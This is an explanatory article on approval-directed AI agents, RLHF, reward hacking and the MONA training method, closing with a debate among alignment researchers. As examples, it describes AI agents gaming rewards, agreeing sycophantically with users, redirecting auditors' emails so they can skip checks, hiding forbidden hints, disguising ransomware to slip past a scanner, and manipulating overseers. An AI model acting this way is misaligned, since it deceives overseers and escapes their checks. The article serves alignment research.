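# Approval-directed AI agents and the limits of human foresight

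## What an approval-directed agent is

An approval-directed agent is an AI system that predicts how highly a human overseer would rate each action open to it, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. The overseer can be one person, a group, or people working with software. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), proposed the design in 2014 as an alternative to machines that pursue goals.

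An approval-directed agent takes future consequences into account only through the overseer's rating of its actions. If an action would cause serious trouble in a year, but the overseer would not foresee the trouble even after careful thought, the overseer would rate the action well and the agent would take it. The results therefore depend on a fairly ordinary human skill, predicting what an action will lead to.

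### Arthur and Hugh

Christiano explained the idea with two characters in an essay preserved on the explanatory website Arbital as *Approval directed agents*. Hugh is a human overseer. Arthur is an agent that estimates the rating Hugh would give each action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In symbols, if R(a) is the rating Hugh would give to action a, Arthur picks the a for which E[R(a)] is largest. E is an average over possibilities, which Arthur needs because it usually cannot tell exactly what Hugh would say.

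Hugh usually does not have to rate anything. In the simplest version of the proposal, the designer already has a system that can assign a probability to any English sentence. A program uses this system to estimate how good Hugh would say an action is, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the current situation and had a few hours to think. The program repeats this for each action and chooses the one with the highest estimated rating. In a harder version, Arthur has only examples of Hugh's past ratings and must learn the pattern from them. Christiano felt less comfortable with this version, though it is closer to how developers train AI systems today.

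A goal-directed agent, by contrast, has an objective, such as winning a game or raising a company's profit, and takes whichever action it expects to serve that objective best. Arthur's choices depend on Hugh's forecasts instead of Arthur's own. In Christiano's chess example, an ideal player makes moves that are actually good, while Arthur makes moves that Hugh thinks are good. If Hugh is a club player, Arthur plays like a club player who has hours for every move, even if Arthur could work out how to beat a grandmaster.

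Christiano favours this design mainly because of how it behaves when its designer makes a mistake. A machine with a slightly wrong goal has an incentive to hide the problem and work against its users. If Hugh is apathetic and rates proposals superficially, Arthur merely behaves in a lackadaisical way, and Hugh soon notices, unless he deliberately approved of actions that concealed the mistake. Christiano also expected the design to capture most of the benefits of goal-directed behaviour while being easier to define.

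### The lower of two abilities

Christiano wrote that the quality of Arthur's decisions is limited by "the minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's ability". An action has to look good to both of them. Arthur's ability sets the limit when Arthur fails to think of a clever action or misjudges what Hugh would say about it. If Arthur predicts Hugh perfectly, Hugh's ability sets the limit.

Hugh's foresight is part of that limit because Christiano wants him to rate one action higher than another if he expects it to have better consequences. Each rating therefore depends on Hugh's forecast of what the action will cause and his judgment of how good that would be. In the thought experiment, Hugh understands the present situation and has time to reflect, but he does not know the future.

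If Hugh can reliably see only three moves ahead in the chess game, he will give a low rating to a sacrifice that wins on the sixth move, because he sees only the lost piece. Arthur won't play it, even though he has found the win. If another move wins a pawn at once but loses the queen on the fifth move, Hugh will rate it highly and Arthur will play it, even though Arthur may know the queen will be lost. The minimum is best read as a ceiling, since the argument doesn't guarantee that Arthur will do as well as Hugh would have done alone. Christiano also listed ways to raise the ceiling, including more thinking time, assistants and help from the AI itself.

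Even an overseer with excellent foresight can spoil the result with a bad rating scale. In another of Christiano's examples, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Suppose Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else. Driving then has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives, accepting a 1% risk of disaster to save a little time. Christiano's remedy is to make the ratings reflect the stakes. Suppose, for illustration, that a safe crossing gets 1, a collapse gets 0, and waiting gets 0.995 in either case. Driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur waits. Hugh can also withhold a high rating from any crossing that Arthur did not know was safe.

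In a companion essay on Arbital, Christiano grouped approval-directed agents with some closely related designs as "act-based agents" and wrote that their common drawback is that "they only have as much foresight as the user". He added that in some sense this is why they are robust. The agent will not carry out a plan that no human can follow, however brilliant or harmful. But for the agent to behave wisely, the user has to be wise, or at least not too far behind the machine. Christiano thought it would be fine if a person needed days to evaluate a decision that the AI made in seconds.

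### Reinforcement learning and reward hacking

Most of the evidence about agents and approval comes from reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. It then adjusts its rule for choosing actions (its policy) to collect more reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as an example. The thermostat observes the room's temperature, turns the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random, but over many trials it learns to heat the room when it is cold.

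Rewards arrive over time, so a designer has to decide how much the later ones count. The usual target is a discounted sum,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The total future reward to be expected after taking an action in a given situation is its action value. An agent that plans well picks actions with high action values, even when the immediate reward is poor. With γ at 0, everything after the first term vanishes. The agent then makes a greedy choice: it takes the action with the highest score now and does no further planning. Arthur's choice is greedy in this sense, with Hugh's expected rating as the score.

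*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a training method built on Christiano's idea, defines reward hacking as earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. An everyday single-step example is a chatbot that agrees with its users' mistaken beliefs because people tend to rate agreement highly. Multi-step reward hacking needs at least two steps, each useless without the other, as when an agent blocks a camera and later does what the camera would have caught.

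### Three kinds of short-sightedness

Writers often call approval-directed agents short-sighted, or "myopic". The word can refer to the agent's training, its reasoning or its overseer, and a claim that is true of one may not be true of the others.

Myopic optimization reinforces an action only for its immediate score, never for later rewards, but it can still produce far-sighted behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models write coherent paragraphs even though they learn by predicting one small piece of text at a time. More importantly, the immediate score can itself reflect long-term consequences. For example, a chess coach might mark each of a pupil's moves out of ten and never mention who won. If the coach is a grandmaster who marks a quiet pawn move highly because it will matter in the endgame, the pupil learns to prepare endgames. Farquhar and colleagues call such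 a mark non-myopic approval, an overseer's estimate of how much an action helps in the long run. If every mark equalled the true action value, choosing the highest-marked action each time would be as good as full planning.

Arthur's internal reasoning may still have to extend far into the future to predict Hugh. If Hugh would spend three hours tracing the effects of a new road on a town's traffic, Arthur needs a way to reach the same conclusion, and the obvious way is to trace those effects too. Christiano saw a difficulty, since an agent that performs calculations because they help it predict Hugh already has a kind of internal goal. His answer was to make Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed too, so that Arthur performs a calculation because Hugh would approve of it. He was not sure this could work in practice, and called it probably the most important question for follow-up research.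 Farquhar and colleagues also qualify their own method, writing that it removes one incentive for long-range scheming but does not guarantee that a trained model will never scheme.

An overseer's limited foresight limits the ratings they give. A longer training horizon does not correct wrong ratings, but it can shift part of the forecasting from the person to the machine. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Human raters compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, from which they could hardly judge how a whole game would end. The training procedure fitted a model to these comparisons and then had the agent maximize the sum of predicted rewards over many steps, so the agent learned for itself which early moves led to good-looking clips later. This is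 nearly the reverse of Arthur's arrangement, in which all the foresight has to come from the rating.

### How RLHF resembles the proposal, and where it differs

The 2017 work was an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known when OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. Lambert describes the basic recipe for a language model in three steps. Developers start with a model that can follow instructions. They collect human judgments about which of two responses is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. Then they train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model usually rests on a simple formula: if it gives two responses the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

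exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%.

As with Arthur, a learned prediction of human approval guides the system, and the person who supplied the approval need not be present. The timing is usually the same too, since a rater judges a piece of medical or financial advice before anyone has acted on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, base their analysis on this timing. They call a rating foresight feedback if it depends on the rater's own prediction of what will follow, and hindsight feedback if the rater gives it after seeing the consequences, real or simulated. A shopper who buys a television through a sales chatbot gives foresight feedback by scoring the chatbot at the end of the conversation, and hindsight feedback by scoring it after using the television for a month. Liang and colleagues note that foresight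 feedback has a further weakness, because the chatbot's own words can shape the prediction its score depends on.

RLHF often shares Arthur's short horizon too. Lambert explains that in the standard setup, an episode is one prompt and one response, with a single reward for the whole response. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, write this as a decision problem with a horizon of one step (LLMs are large language models, the kind behind chatbots). The length of that horizon depends on what counts as a step. A response may run to hundreds of words, and a model can learn a good deal of planning within it. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that the same training can also be described with each small piece of text as a separate action.

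Other forms of training optimize further ahead. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) extends RLHF to whole conversations. Raters compare complete dialogues, and the algorithm estimates how much each turn contributed to the final preference, including effects that nobody would have noticed at the time. For agents that use tools over many steps, Zhang and colleagues describe training on a discounted sum of rewards, some for progress and some for finishing the task. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, where the reward depends on whether the answer is right, not on a rater's approval. Lambert writes that RLHF is now just one part of the training that follows pretraining on text. The relevance of results from current AI systems to approval-directed agents therefore depends on how much of each system's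 training relied on ratings and how far ahead that training optimized.

Christiano's Hugh also has much more time to deliberate, at least hypothetically. He gets a few hours per action, while the contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues spent an average of three to five seconds on each comparison. Evidence about hurried raters may make the proposal look worse than it is, unless people who think for hours make much the same mistakes.

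That possibility can be measured, so the first empirical question is how large and how systematic human errors of foresight are. An overseer who errs randomly in both directions poses a different problem from one who regularly overrates whatever looks promising at the start. The second question is what an agent does with those errors when it relies on the overseer's judgment to choose actions. The agent might reproduce the errors, smooth some of them out, or choose exactly those actions about which the overseer is most wrong.

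## How an overseer's errors pass into greedy choices

An approval-directed agent picks the action its overseer rates highest, so its choices don't change if the overseer rates every action ten points too high. But if the overseer overrates only one bad action by ten points, the agent may take that action whenever it is available. The damage therefore depends on which actions the overseer misrates as well as on the size of the errors. Results from reinforcement learning and decision analysis make it possible to estimate this damage.

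### Approval without errors

The natural yardstick for a rating is the action value. For a situation s and an action a, it is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)].

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, and V(s′) is the total reward expected from s′ onward. V depends on who acts later and how well. If every later choice is the best possible, the result is the optimal action value, Q*.

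Farquhar and colleagues split the agent's score the same way, into an immediate reward and an approval that stands in for everything afterwards. They prove two theorems about error-free approval. In Theorem C.3, the overseer's approval equals the value of the next situation under optimal play. The agent's score is then Q*, and always taking the action with the highest Q* is optimal.

Theorem C.4 requires less of the overseer. Suppose Hugh is a mediocre chess player who knows exactly how often he would win from any position if he played the rest of the game himself. His usual move leads to a position he would win half the time, and a move he would never have thought of leads to one he would win 60% of the time. The agent takes the second move. It improves on Hugh's play in the same way at every later turn, so its actual chance of winning is at least 60%. From any starting point, the agent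 does at least as well as the overseer would have done. Farquhar and colleagues call this a one-step improvement on the expert and plain imitation a zero-step improvement.

The agent can therefore play better than Hugh, but only as well as his skill at judging allows. Theorem C.4 allows Hugh to play badly but requires him to know exactly how his own bad play would turn out. To know this, he has to forecast his later choices and how the world would respond to them, and both theorems assume that such forecasts are correct.

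### A small error at every step

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, worked out how much a greedy agent can lose when its scores are only roughly right. Suppose no rating differs from the optimal action value by more than e, for any action in any situation. Then the agent's total discounted reward falls short of the best possible by at most

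2e / (1 − γ).

The agent takes action b instead of the best action a only if b's rating is at least as high as a's. At worst, the overseer has rated b too high by e and a too low by e, so b is worse than a by at most 2e. The agent can make such a mistake at every step, so the total loss is at most 2e(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2e/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the most any agent can collect is 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. If the ratings are right to within 0.05, the agent loses at most 10 of that 100.

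An agent that always takes the action its overseer rates highest can lose far more than the size of the overseer's errors. Suppose a machine has two buttons, one giving a reward of 0.9 per press and the other 0.8, and each press counts 0.99 times as much as the one before. Always pressing the better button earns 90. Pressing the worse button once and the better one ever after earns 0.8 + 0.99 × 90 = 89.9. An overseer who underrates the better press by 0.05 and overrates the worse one by 0.05 rates both at 89.95. An agent that breaks this tie the wrong way every time earns 80, a loss of 10.

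An error of 0.05 is 5 percent of the range of rewards, which run from 0 to 1, but only 0.05 percent of the range of action values, which run from 0 to 100. At e = 0.5, half a percent of the action-value range, the bound reaches 100, the full range, and so guarantees nothing. Few people could forecast an action's long-run value that accurately. The bound is more useful for showing how small errors accumulate than for reassurance.

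Only the comparison between ratings affects the choice. The overseer could misjudge the whole machine by 40 points without changing the choice, provided the same 40 points went into both ratings. So e needs to cover only the error that remains after subtracting the error common to all the actions on offer.

The same reasoning weakens Theorem C.4 by the same amount. If Hugh's estimates of how he would fare are off by up to e, the agent may do worse than Hugh by as much as 2e/(1 − γ). The guarantee that the agent at least matches its overseer is then only approximate, and for long tasks it may barely hold.

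Singh and Yee caution that nobody can compute e directly without already knowing the optimal values, and that e is the largest error anywhere, so one badly misjudged situation determines its value for every situation. They also warn that a small loss in discounted reward can hide complete failure. Suppose the only reward is 1 point for reaching a goal 50 steps away, and γ is 0.9. That point is worth about 0.005 at the start, so an agent that never reaches the goal has lost almost nothing by this measure. Discounting would shrink the weight of a distant disaster in the same way.

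On average, though, greedy agents often do much better than the worst case. Farahmand's *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* tries to explain why agents can perform almost optimally even when their estimated action values are far off. If one chess move saves the queen and every other move loses it, a coach can misjudge all of them and still rank the right one first. Errors change the choice only in close calls, where the gap in value between the best action and a rival is at most 2e, and the agent then loses only that gap. Farahmand's bound on the average loss is proportional to e^(1+ζ), where ζ is larger when close calls are rarer. At ζ = 1, halving the errors cuts the bound to a quarter.

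### Consequences beyond the overseer's view

An overseer with limited foresight errs by leaving out distant consequences while counting near ones. Suppose γ is still 0.99, rewards are still between 0 and 1, and the overseer rates each action by correctly adding up the discounted rewards of the next 50 steps. Those steps can be worth at most 1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁴⁹, or about 39.5 out of a possible total of 100. The steps after them can be worth up to 0.99⁵⁰ × 100, or about 60.5, and the overseer's ratings omit all of it.

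The part the overseer doesn't see does harm only where it differs between the available actions, so the agent need not lose 60 points. If a delivery firm is choosing between two routes for today's parcels, next year looks much the same either way, and ignoring it does no harm. But if the firm is deciding whether to skip the van's oil change, most of what matters may lie outside the overseer's view.

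The overseer also reassesses the situation at every step. If the engine is going to fail in 60 steps, the overseer will be able to foresee the failure ten steps from now. If an oil change would still prevent it then, the agent will have the oil changed. Lasting harm comes from consequences that the overseer can foresee only after it's too late to avoid them.

Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, made this dependence precise (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of acting step by step). Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, restate and tighten their result. It uses two measurements:

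- Action variation, δ, is how much the choice of action can change what comes next. For two actions in the same situation, add up the absolute differences between their probabilities of leading to each possible next situation. The largest such total is δ. It runs from 0, where actions have no influence on what follows, to 2, where they lead to entirely different situations.
- Value-function variation, κ, is the difference in value between the best and worst situations to be in, for someone who plans optimally over the shorter horizon.

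If the true discount factor is γ and the planner uses a smaller one, g, the loss is at most

(δ/2) · κ · (γ − g) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − δ/2))].

With γ = 0.99 and g = 0.98, the weight the planner gives the future fades gradually over roughly 50 steps. In the worst case, where δ is 2 and κ is at its maximum of 50, the bound is 50 points out of 100. If an action can shift the probabilities of what follows by at most one percentage point, δ is 0.02 and the bound falls to about 25. If κ is also only 5, because no situation is much better than another, the bound is about 2.5. At δ = 0 the bound is zero, so even a completely short-sighted agent loses nothing. Lefebvre and Durand give the example of a recommender system whose current suggestions don't affect how later ones turn out.

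These figures assume that the planner predicts correctly as far as it looks. With poor predictions, looking further can make choices worse. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) generated 1,000 random decision problems, each with ten situations and two actions. A program estimated how each problem worked from 5 to 50 short runs of random actions, then planned with those estimates. The true discount factor was always 0.99, but planning with a smaller one could give better results. The best discount factor for planning rose as the program got more data.

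They explain this as overfitting, or mistaking accidents in the data for real patterns. There are 1,024 possible policies for such a problem. If the planner considers only immediate rewards, which are known, and there are no ties, only one policy can come out as best. As the horizon lengthens, at least 256 can, depending on what the planner believes about cause and effect, so there are more ways for false beliefs to lead it to a bad one. A person's errors about the distant future may not resemble a program's sampling errors. Still, the result is a reason to think that an overseer who ignores the far future can sometimes do better than one who guesses at it.

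Even with perfect predictions, a somewhat longer view can be worse than a very short one. Farquhar and colleagues give a three-step example in which the only real choice is between an upper and a lower path at the start. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path and collects 91 in total, while an agent that looks two steps ahead takes the lower path and collects −91. This would happen if the rewards were 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower. The upper path is ahead by 1 to −1 after the first step and the lower path by 9 to −9 after the second, but the upper path has the higher total after the third.

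Here the agent's own optimization horizon changes, but the same calculation applies to an overseer. An overseer who learned to see two steps ahead instead of one would switch their approval from the good path to the bad one. Partial improvements in foresight can therefore make the overseer's choice worse, although seeing all the way to the end is certain to help.

### Why the top-rated action tends to be overrated

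An overseer may rate an action highly because it is good, because the overseer has overestimated it, or both. An agent that picks the highest-rated action therefore selects for overestimates as well as for good actions, so overestimates are overrepresented among the errors that affect its choices.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate is correct on average but has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks it should expect to be disappointed by that much. With ten options, the expected disappointment is 1.54.

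*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the general proof. The chosen option is rated at least as high as the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning its rating minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error. If the ratings are right on average, the best option's error averages zero, so the chosen option's error averages at least zero.

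The effect is weaker when some options are clearly better than others. If three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, with the same random errors, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the decision-maker chooses the best option 73% of the time. If they are worth −3, 0 and 3, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. Both disappointment figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, which originally gave the first as 0.22.

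An inventive agent will have many more options to compare. Suppose it considers 100 actions whose true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the overseer's rating errors are independent and follow the same curve. The ratings then have a standard deviation of √2, and the highest of the 100 averages about 3.5. Half of the variance in the ratings comes from error, so on average half of that 3.5 is error too. The chosen action's true value therefore averages about 1.8, compared with about 2.5 for the best available action.

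The agent still does better using these ratings than choosing at random, which would be worth 0 on average. If all the ratings are equally noisy, no other way of using them would do better. The overseer will overestimate the result, but that alone doesn't make the choice bad.

The agent does choose badly if the overseer understands some actions much better than others. Suppose 50 of the 100 actions are familiar, with rating errors of standard deviation 0.5, and 50 are novel, with errors of standard deviation 2. Both groups are equally good on average. The highest-rated familiar action will have a rating of about 2.5 and a true value of about 2. The highest-rated novel action will have a rating of about 5 and a true value of about 1. The agent will nearly always take the novel action, because the overseer understands it less.

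Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with what one would have expected beforehand, and giving noisy estimates less weight. In this example the overseer should multiply the familiar ratings by 0.8 and the novel ones by 0.2, after which the familiar action scores higher, 2 to 1. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a retrospective, mentions a 2007 paper co-written by its author that took a similar statistical approach. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probabilities. An overseer who underestimates how little they understand novel actions will shrink those ratings too little.

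Ben-Haim suggests setting a minimum acceptable value instead, and choosing the option that can withstand the largest error and still meet it. For a single action this robustness is

(rating − minimum) / typical size of error.

If the minimum is 1, the familiar action has a robustness of about 3 and the novel one about 2, so the familiar action wins. If the minimum is 2, the novel action wins, with a robustness of about 1.5 against 1. The overseer no longer needs a full set of probabilities but still needs to know how unreliable each rating is, and a high minimum again favours unfamiliar actions.

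A larger search can also turn a rare mistake into a near certainty, even when the overseer's judgment gets no worse. Suppose one action in a thousand is disastrous, but its flaw is hidden and the overseer gives it the top rating. An agent that considers ten actions has about a 1% chance of finding such an action, while an agent that considers 5,000 has about a 99% chance of finding at least one, and will then take it.

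### Random errors and shared ones

An obvious answer to noisy ratings is to ask more people. How well this works depends on what their errors have in common.

Smith and Winkler discuss errors that affect all the options together. Rival plans for developing an oil field, for instance, may all rely on one estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good, but the ranking may hardly change. They illustrate the effect with two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, so on average the chosen option looks better than it is. If the errors always go the same way, that chance falls to 50%, and the chosen option is no longer overestimated on average. A shared error can still do harm if one option is not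 to drill, because the value of that option doesn't depend on the oil estimate.

Errors that all the raters share about one particular action are more troublesome, because asking more raters doesn't remove them. In the table, the agent chooses among the same 100 equally noisy actions as before, the best of which is worth about 2.51, and acts on the raters' average rating.

| Who rates | Top average rating | True value of that action |
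|---|---|---|
| One rater | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 25 raters with independent errors | 2.56 | 2.46 |
| 25 raters who share half of the error variance | 3.09 | 2.03 |
| 25 raters who share all of it | 3.55 | 1.77 |

With independent errors, 25 raters recover almost the whole loss. If the raters share half of the error variance, even an unlimited number of them would only bring the true value to about 2.05. Raters are likely to share errors of foresight, since people who judge an action before anything has happened are all missing the same facts.

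An approval-directed agent also does some averaging of its own. Arthur acts on the rating he expects from Hugh, so differences between Hugh's good and bad days largely cancel out. But if Hugh habitually overrates whatever looks promising at the start, Arthur will reproduce that error more accurately as he gets better at predicting Hugh. Knowing that his prediction may be wrong does not help Arthur, because Hugh himself is wrong about the world.

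### What the agent has a reason to influence

These results all concern the overseer's misjudgments of individual actions. An agent that plans ahead can also cause misjudgments, by acting now so that its later actions earn better ratings than they deserve. Farquhar and colleagues address this in Theorem 3.1 by identifying the future events that an agent has an incentive to control.

The MONA paper represents each agent's situation with a causal influence diagram, in which points stand for actions, states of the world and rewards, and arrows show what affects what. In the diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning, arrows run from the present action to the state it affects, and then through every later state. Each state has an arrow to its own reward, and all the rewards count towards what the agent maximizes. The diagram for MONA has the same chain of states, but only the present reward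 and the present approval count.

An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward the agent is trained to maximize. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state and reward, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. For the MONA agent, the paths end at the current reward and approval, so it has an incentive to control only the state its action directly affects and the score it gets for that action.

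Suppose an agent handles a firm's payments. On Monday it can file reports, which the overseer rates at 0.5, or redirect the auditors' emails to a folder nobody reads, which the overseer mistakes for harmless tidying and rates at 0.3. On Tuesday, if the auditors are getting their emails, the agent's highest-rated option is to process payments properly, for 0.6. If they aren't, it can skip the checks and get 1.0 for speed. An agent that maximizes its total rating over both days redirects the emails, because 0.3 + 1.0 is more than 0.5 + 0.6. A greedy agent considers only Monday's ratings, so it files the reports even if it knows how redirecting the emails would affect Tuesday's.

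The theorem depends on the overseer rating each action without waiting for its outcome. If the overseer waited until Tuesday evening to rate Monday's action, Tuesday's events could affect the rating, and the agent would again have a reason to control them.

Under the theorem, the agent also still has an incentive to control the approval itself. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their agent has a reason to make a human rater think an action will turn out well. If the agent can describe its own proposals, it can raise a rating in a single step with a misleading description, as effectively as with a better action.

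The absence of an incentive does not guarantee good behaviour either. If the overseer mistakenly rates the email redirection at 0.6, the greedy agent will redirect the email on Monday for that rating alone. On Tuesday, with the auditors out of the way, it will skip the checks. Farquhar and colleagues concede that an agent can stumble into a multi-step reward hack like this, so they cannot prove that short-sighted training rules such hacks out. They consider this much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks, and very unlikely in realistic settings, where long schemes that look good but are harmful are hard to find by chance.

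The optimizer's curse counts somewhat against that judgment about probabilities. A greedy agent picks the first steps with the highest ratings, which tend to be the ones the overseer has overrated, so it will take a harmful first step that looks like good work more often than it would if it chose at random.

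## The dispute over who should predict the consequences

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that leaving long-range forecasting to the overseer makes agents much less capable while adding little safety. The alignment researchers Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger disputed parts of this. Shah later became the senior author of the MONA paper, which cites Ngo's critique.

### Turning approval into reward

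Ngo argued that any system of approval has an equivalent system of rewards. Suppose the overseer's approval gives a number M(s, a) to every action a in every situation s. Then M is the optimal action value for the reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next situation and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The formula rearranges the earlier equation for action values to give the reward. An agent that plans far ahead to collect R will choose the same actions as one that greedily takes the highest M.

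In the earlier payments example, an agent that added up its ratings redirected the auditors' emails. With no discounting, Ngo's formula takes the rating for each of Monday's actions and subtracts the best rating available on Tuesday after that action. The reward is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 for filing and 0.3 − 1.0 = −0.7 for redirecting. Tuesday's ratings stay the same because it is the last day. Filing now leads to a two-day total of 0.5 and redirecting to 0.3, so even a far-sighted agent files the reports.

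Ngo is therefore right that a long horizon isn't dangerous in itself. The trouble in the example came from adding up ratings that already contained forecasts. But the overseer still has to do the forecasting, because R can't be calculated without M. Shah accepted the equivalence, at least for a small set of actions, but asked why anyone would use it. Approval already identifies the good actions, and converting it into reward makes the agent work them out again. Ngo agreed that greedy training would do better than far-sighted training after such a conversion. Another participant objected that the equivalence proves too much, since it also applies to random ratings, and an agent that follows random ratings isn't pursuing any long-term plan.

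Ngo also limited the argument to agents that can't interfere with their own training. If tampering can raise the score, only a far-sighted agent has a reason to seek out situations where tampering works. He doubted this difference would matter in practice, because he thought an agent was very unlikely to stumble on a way to change its training code, and one that changed it knowingly would already have had bad intentions.

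### The cost in competence

Ngo pointed out that in ordinary reinforcement learning, an overseer who can't tell whether an agent's email was a good one can give it a reward of 0 and wait for the reply. If the reply is encouraging, the overseer rewards it, and the agent learns to send more emails like the first. An overseer who gives approval has to judge the email when the agent sends it. It's also easier to judge a speech after hearing the audience's reaction, or a business idea after someone has tried it. Ngo thought that having to rate each move in advance would have delayed AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, by years or decades.

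Shah agreed that this is a significant handicap. But he replied that someone has to predict long-term effects, since nobody can wait a hundred years to give feedback on one action. If the agent does the predicting, people need a way to ensure that it chooses by their standards, and he knew of no good one. Ngo had already conceded part of this, writing that plans lasting years or decades would need predictions under either arrangement.

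Shah's reply is weak for consequences that appear within minutes, such as those of a wrong turn, because the overseer can wait and see them. For consequences a century away, both kinds of training depend on forecasts. The choice between them matters most for effects that take weeks or a few years to appear, where waiting is possible but difficult. Ngo expected simulation to make much of that waiting easy.

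Shah also suggested a compromise in which the overseer watches a whole episode and then approves or disapproves of each action separately. Ngo called this "semi-myopia". He agreed that it would recover some of the lost competence, but warned that it would bring back manipulation, just as waiting until Tuesday evening would in the payments example.

Farquhar and colleagues later saw something similar in a simulated loan-review task. They had a fixed model finish the task after each of the agent's actions and used the result as the approval. The agent learned to hint at an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary, although it was told to leave nationality out. The fixed model picked up the hints and made decisions that scored better. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) treats how far approval may depend on outcomes as a critical open question for the method.

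### Whether people judge actions better than outcomes

Shah mainly argued that a small mistake in a reward can give an agent an incentive to do something catastrophic, while a small mistake in approval is unlikely to. Simple rewards often encourage gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, because these help with almost any goal. Approval encourages them only if the overseer thinks they are right. One of his examples was a boat-racing agent that earned points by going round in circles, which a person rating each action would not have approved of.

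A person handing out rewards would probably have stopped the boat too, and Shah basically agreed, but he thought people were better at giving approval than at giving rewards. Ngo doubted this for agents that are supposed to find new strategies. He imagined an overseer who approves of whatever seems likely to bring in more berries. If the overseer correctly predicts that gaining power would bring in more berries, the overseer will approve of gaining power. Shah answered that the overseer would disapprove on seeing the agent try to take over the world. Ngo replied that an overseer who can spot such an attempt could equally well punish it with a negative reward.

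A case in the MONA paper suggests that the two aren't quite equal. An agent trained to make money with a computer discovers that it can email ransomware, and a scanner checks its outgoing code. If ordinary reinforcement learning penalizes the agent whenever the scanner catches it, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent gains nothing by compressing the code, even if the overseer has never thought of compression, because compression doesn't make the action look more useful to the overseer. This is an advantage for approval, though it assumes that the disguise itself doesn't impress the overseer.

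Shah and Ngo broadly agreed in the end that they differed over whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Ngo thought people evaluate outcomes by default, while Shah thought they mostly follow habits and rules of thumb and start predicting only when they meet something new. Most people reject killing one person to save five others with the organs, and Shah doubted that they reach that judgment by comparing outcomes. Rules against such acts let an overseer reject some actions whose effects they couldn't foresee, but rules are much less useful for choosing between two unfamiliar research projects that don't break any. Shah conceded that an overseer training a more intelligent agent would probably have to focus on consequences.

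Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, defended approval on different grounds, arguing that many separate judgments would have to go wrong together before a series of approved actions added up to a dangerous plan. Ngo answered that the judgments aren't separate, because the overseer bases all of them on the same expectations. A harmful plan might need five approvals, each with a 10% chance of being given wrongly. It would get through once in 100,000 times if the errors were independent, but once in ten if a single false belief caused all five. The second figure seems closer to the truth for the steps of a single plan.

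Ngo also argued that forecasting can expose an overseer to manipulation. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and has planned a book full of propaganda for AI. To rate the opening paragraph properly, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book, and may be swayed by the propaganda in the prediction. An overseer who can't predict in that much detail can't reward plans that depend on it. That claim seems too strict for some tasks. A manager can approve an order for bolts that match an engineer's drawing without knowing their size, though if the drawing is wrong, the manager will have approved the wrong bolts.

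Hubinger thought imitation escaped this argument. Under imitation, the overseer works out their own answer to a problem, and training moves the agent's answer closer to it. Nobody rates the agent's answer by its expected effects, so training doesn't reward a manipulative answer unless the overseer would have given the same one. Ngo called this a reasonable point in theory but didn't expect imitation to compete with other methods. Shah objected that the overseer presumably chooses an answer because they expect it to work, in which case the overseer still does the forecasting.

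Hubinger cared more about how an agent reasons than about how people train it. He saw short-sighted reasoning as a way to stop agents from deceiving their trainers, and found it plausible that far-sighted training could produce such reasoning. Shah and Ngo agreed that such reasoning would be valuable, but neither expected short-sighted training to lead to it.

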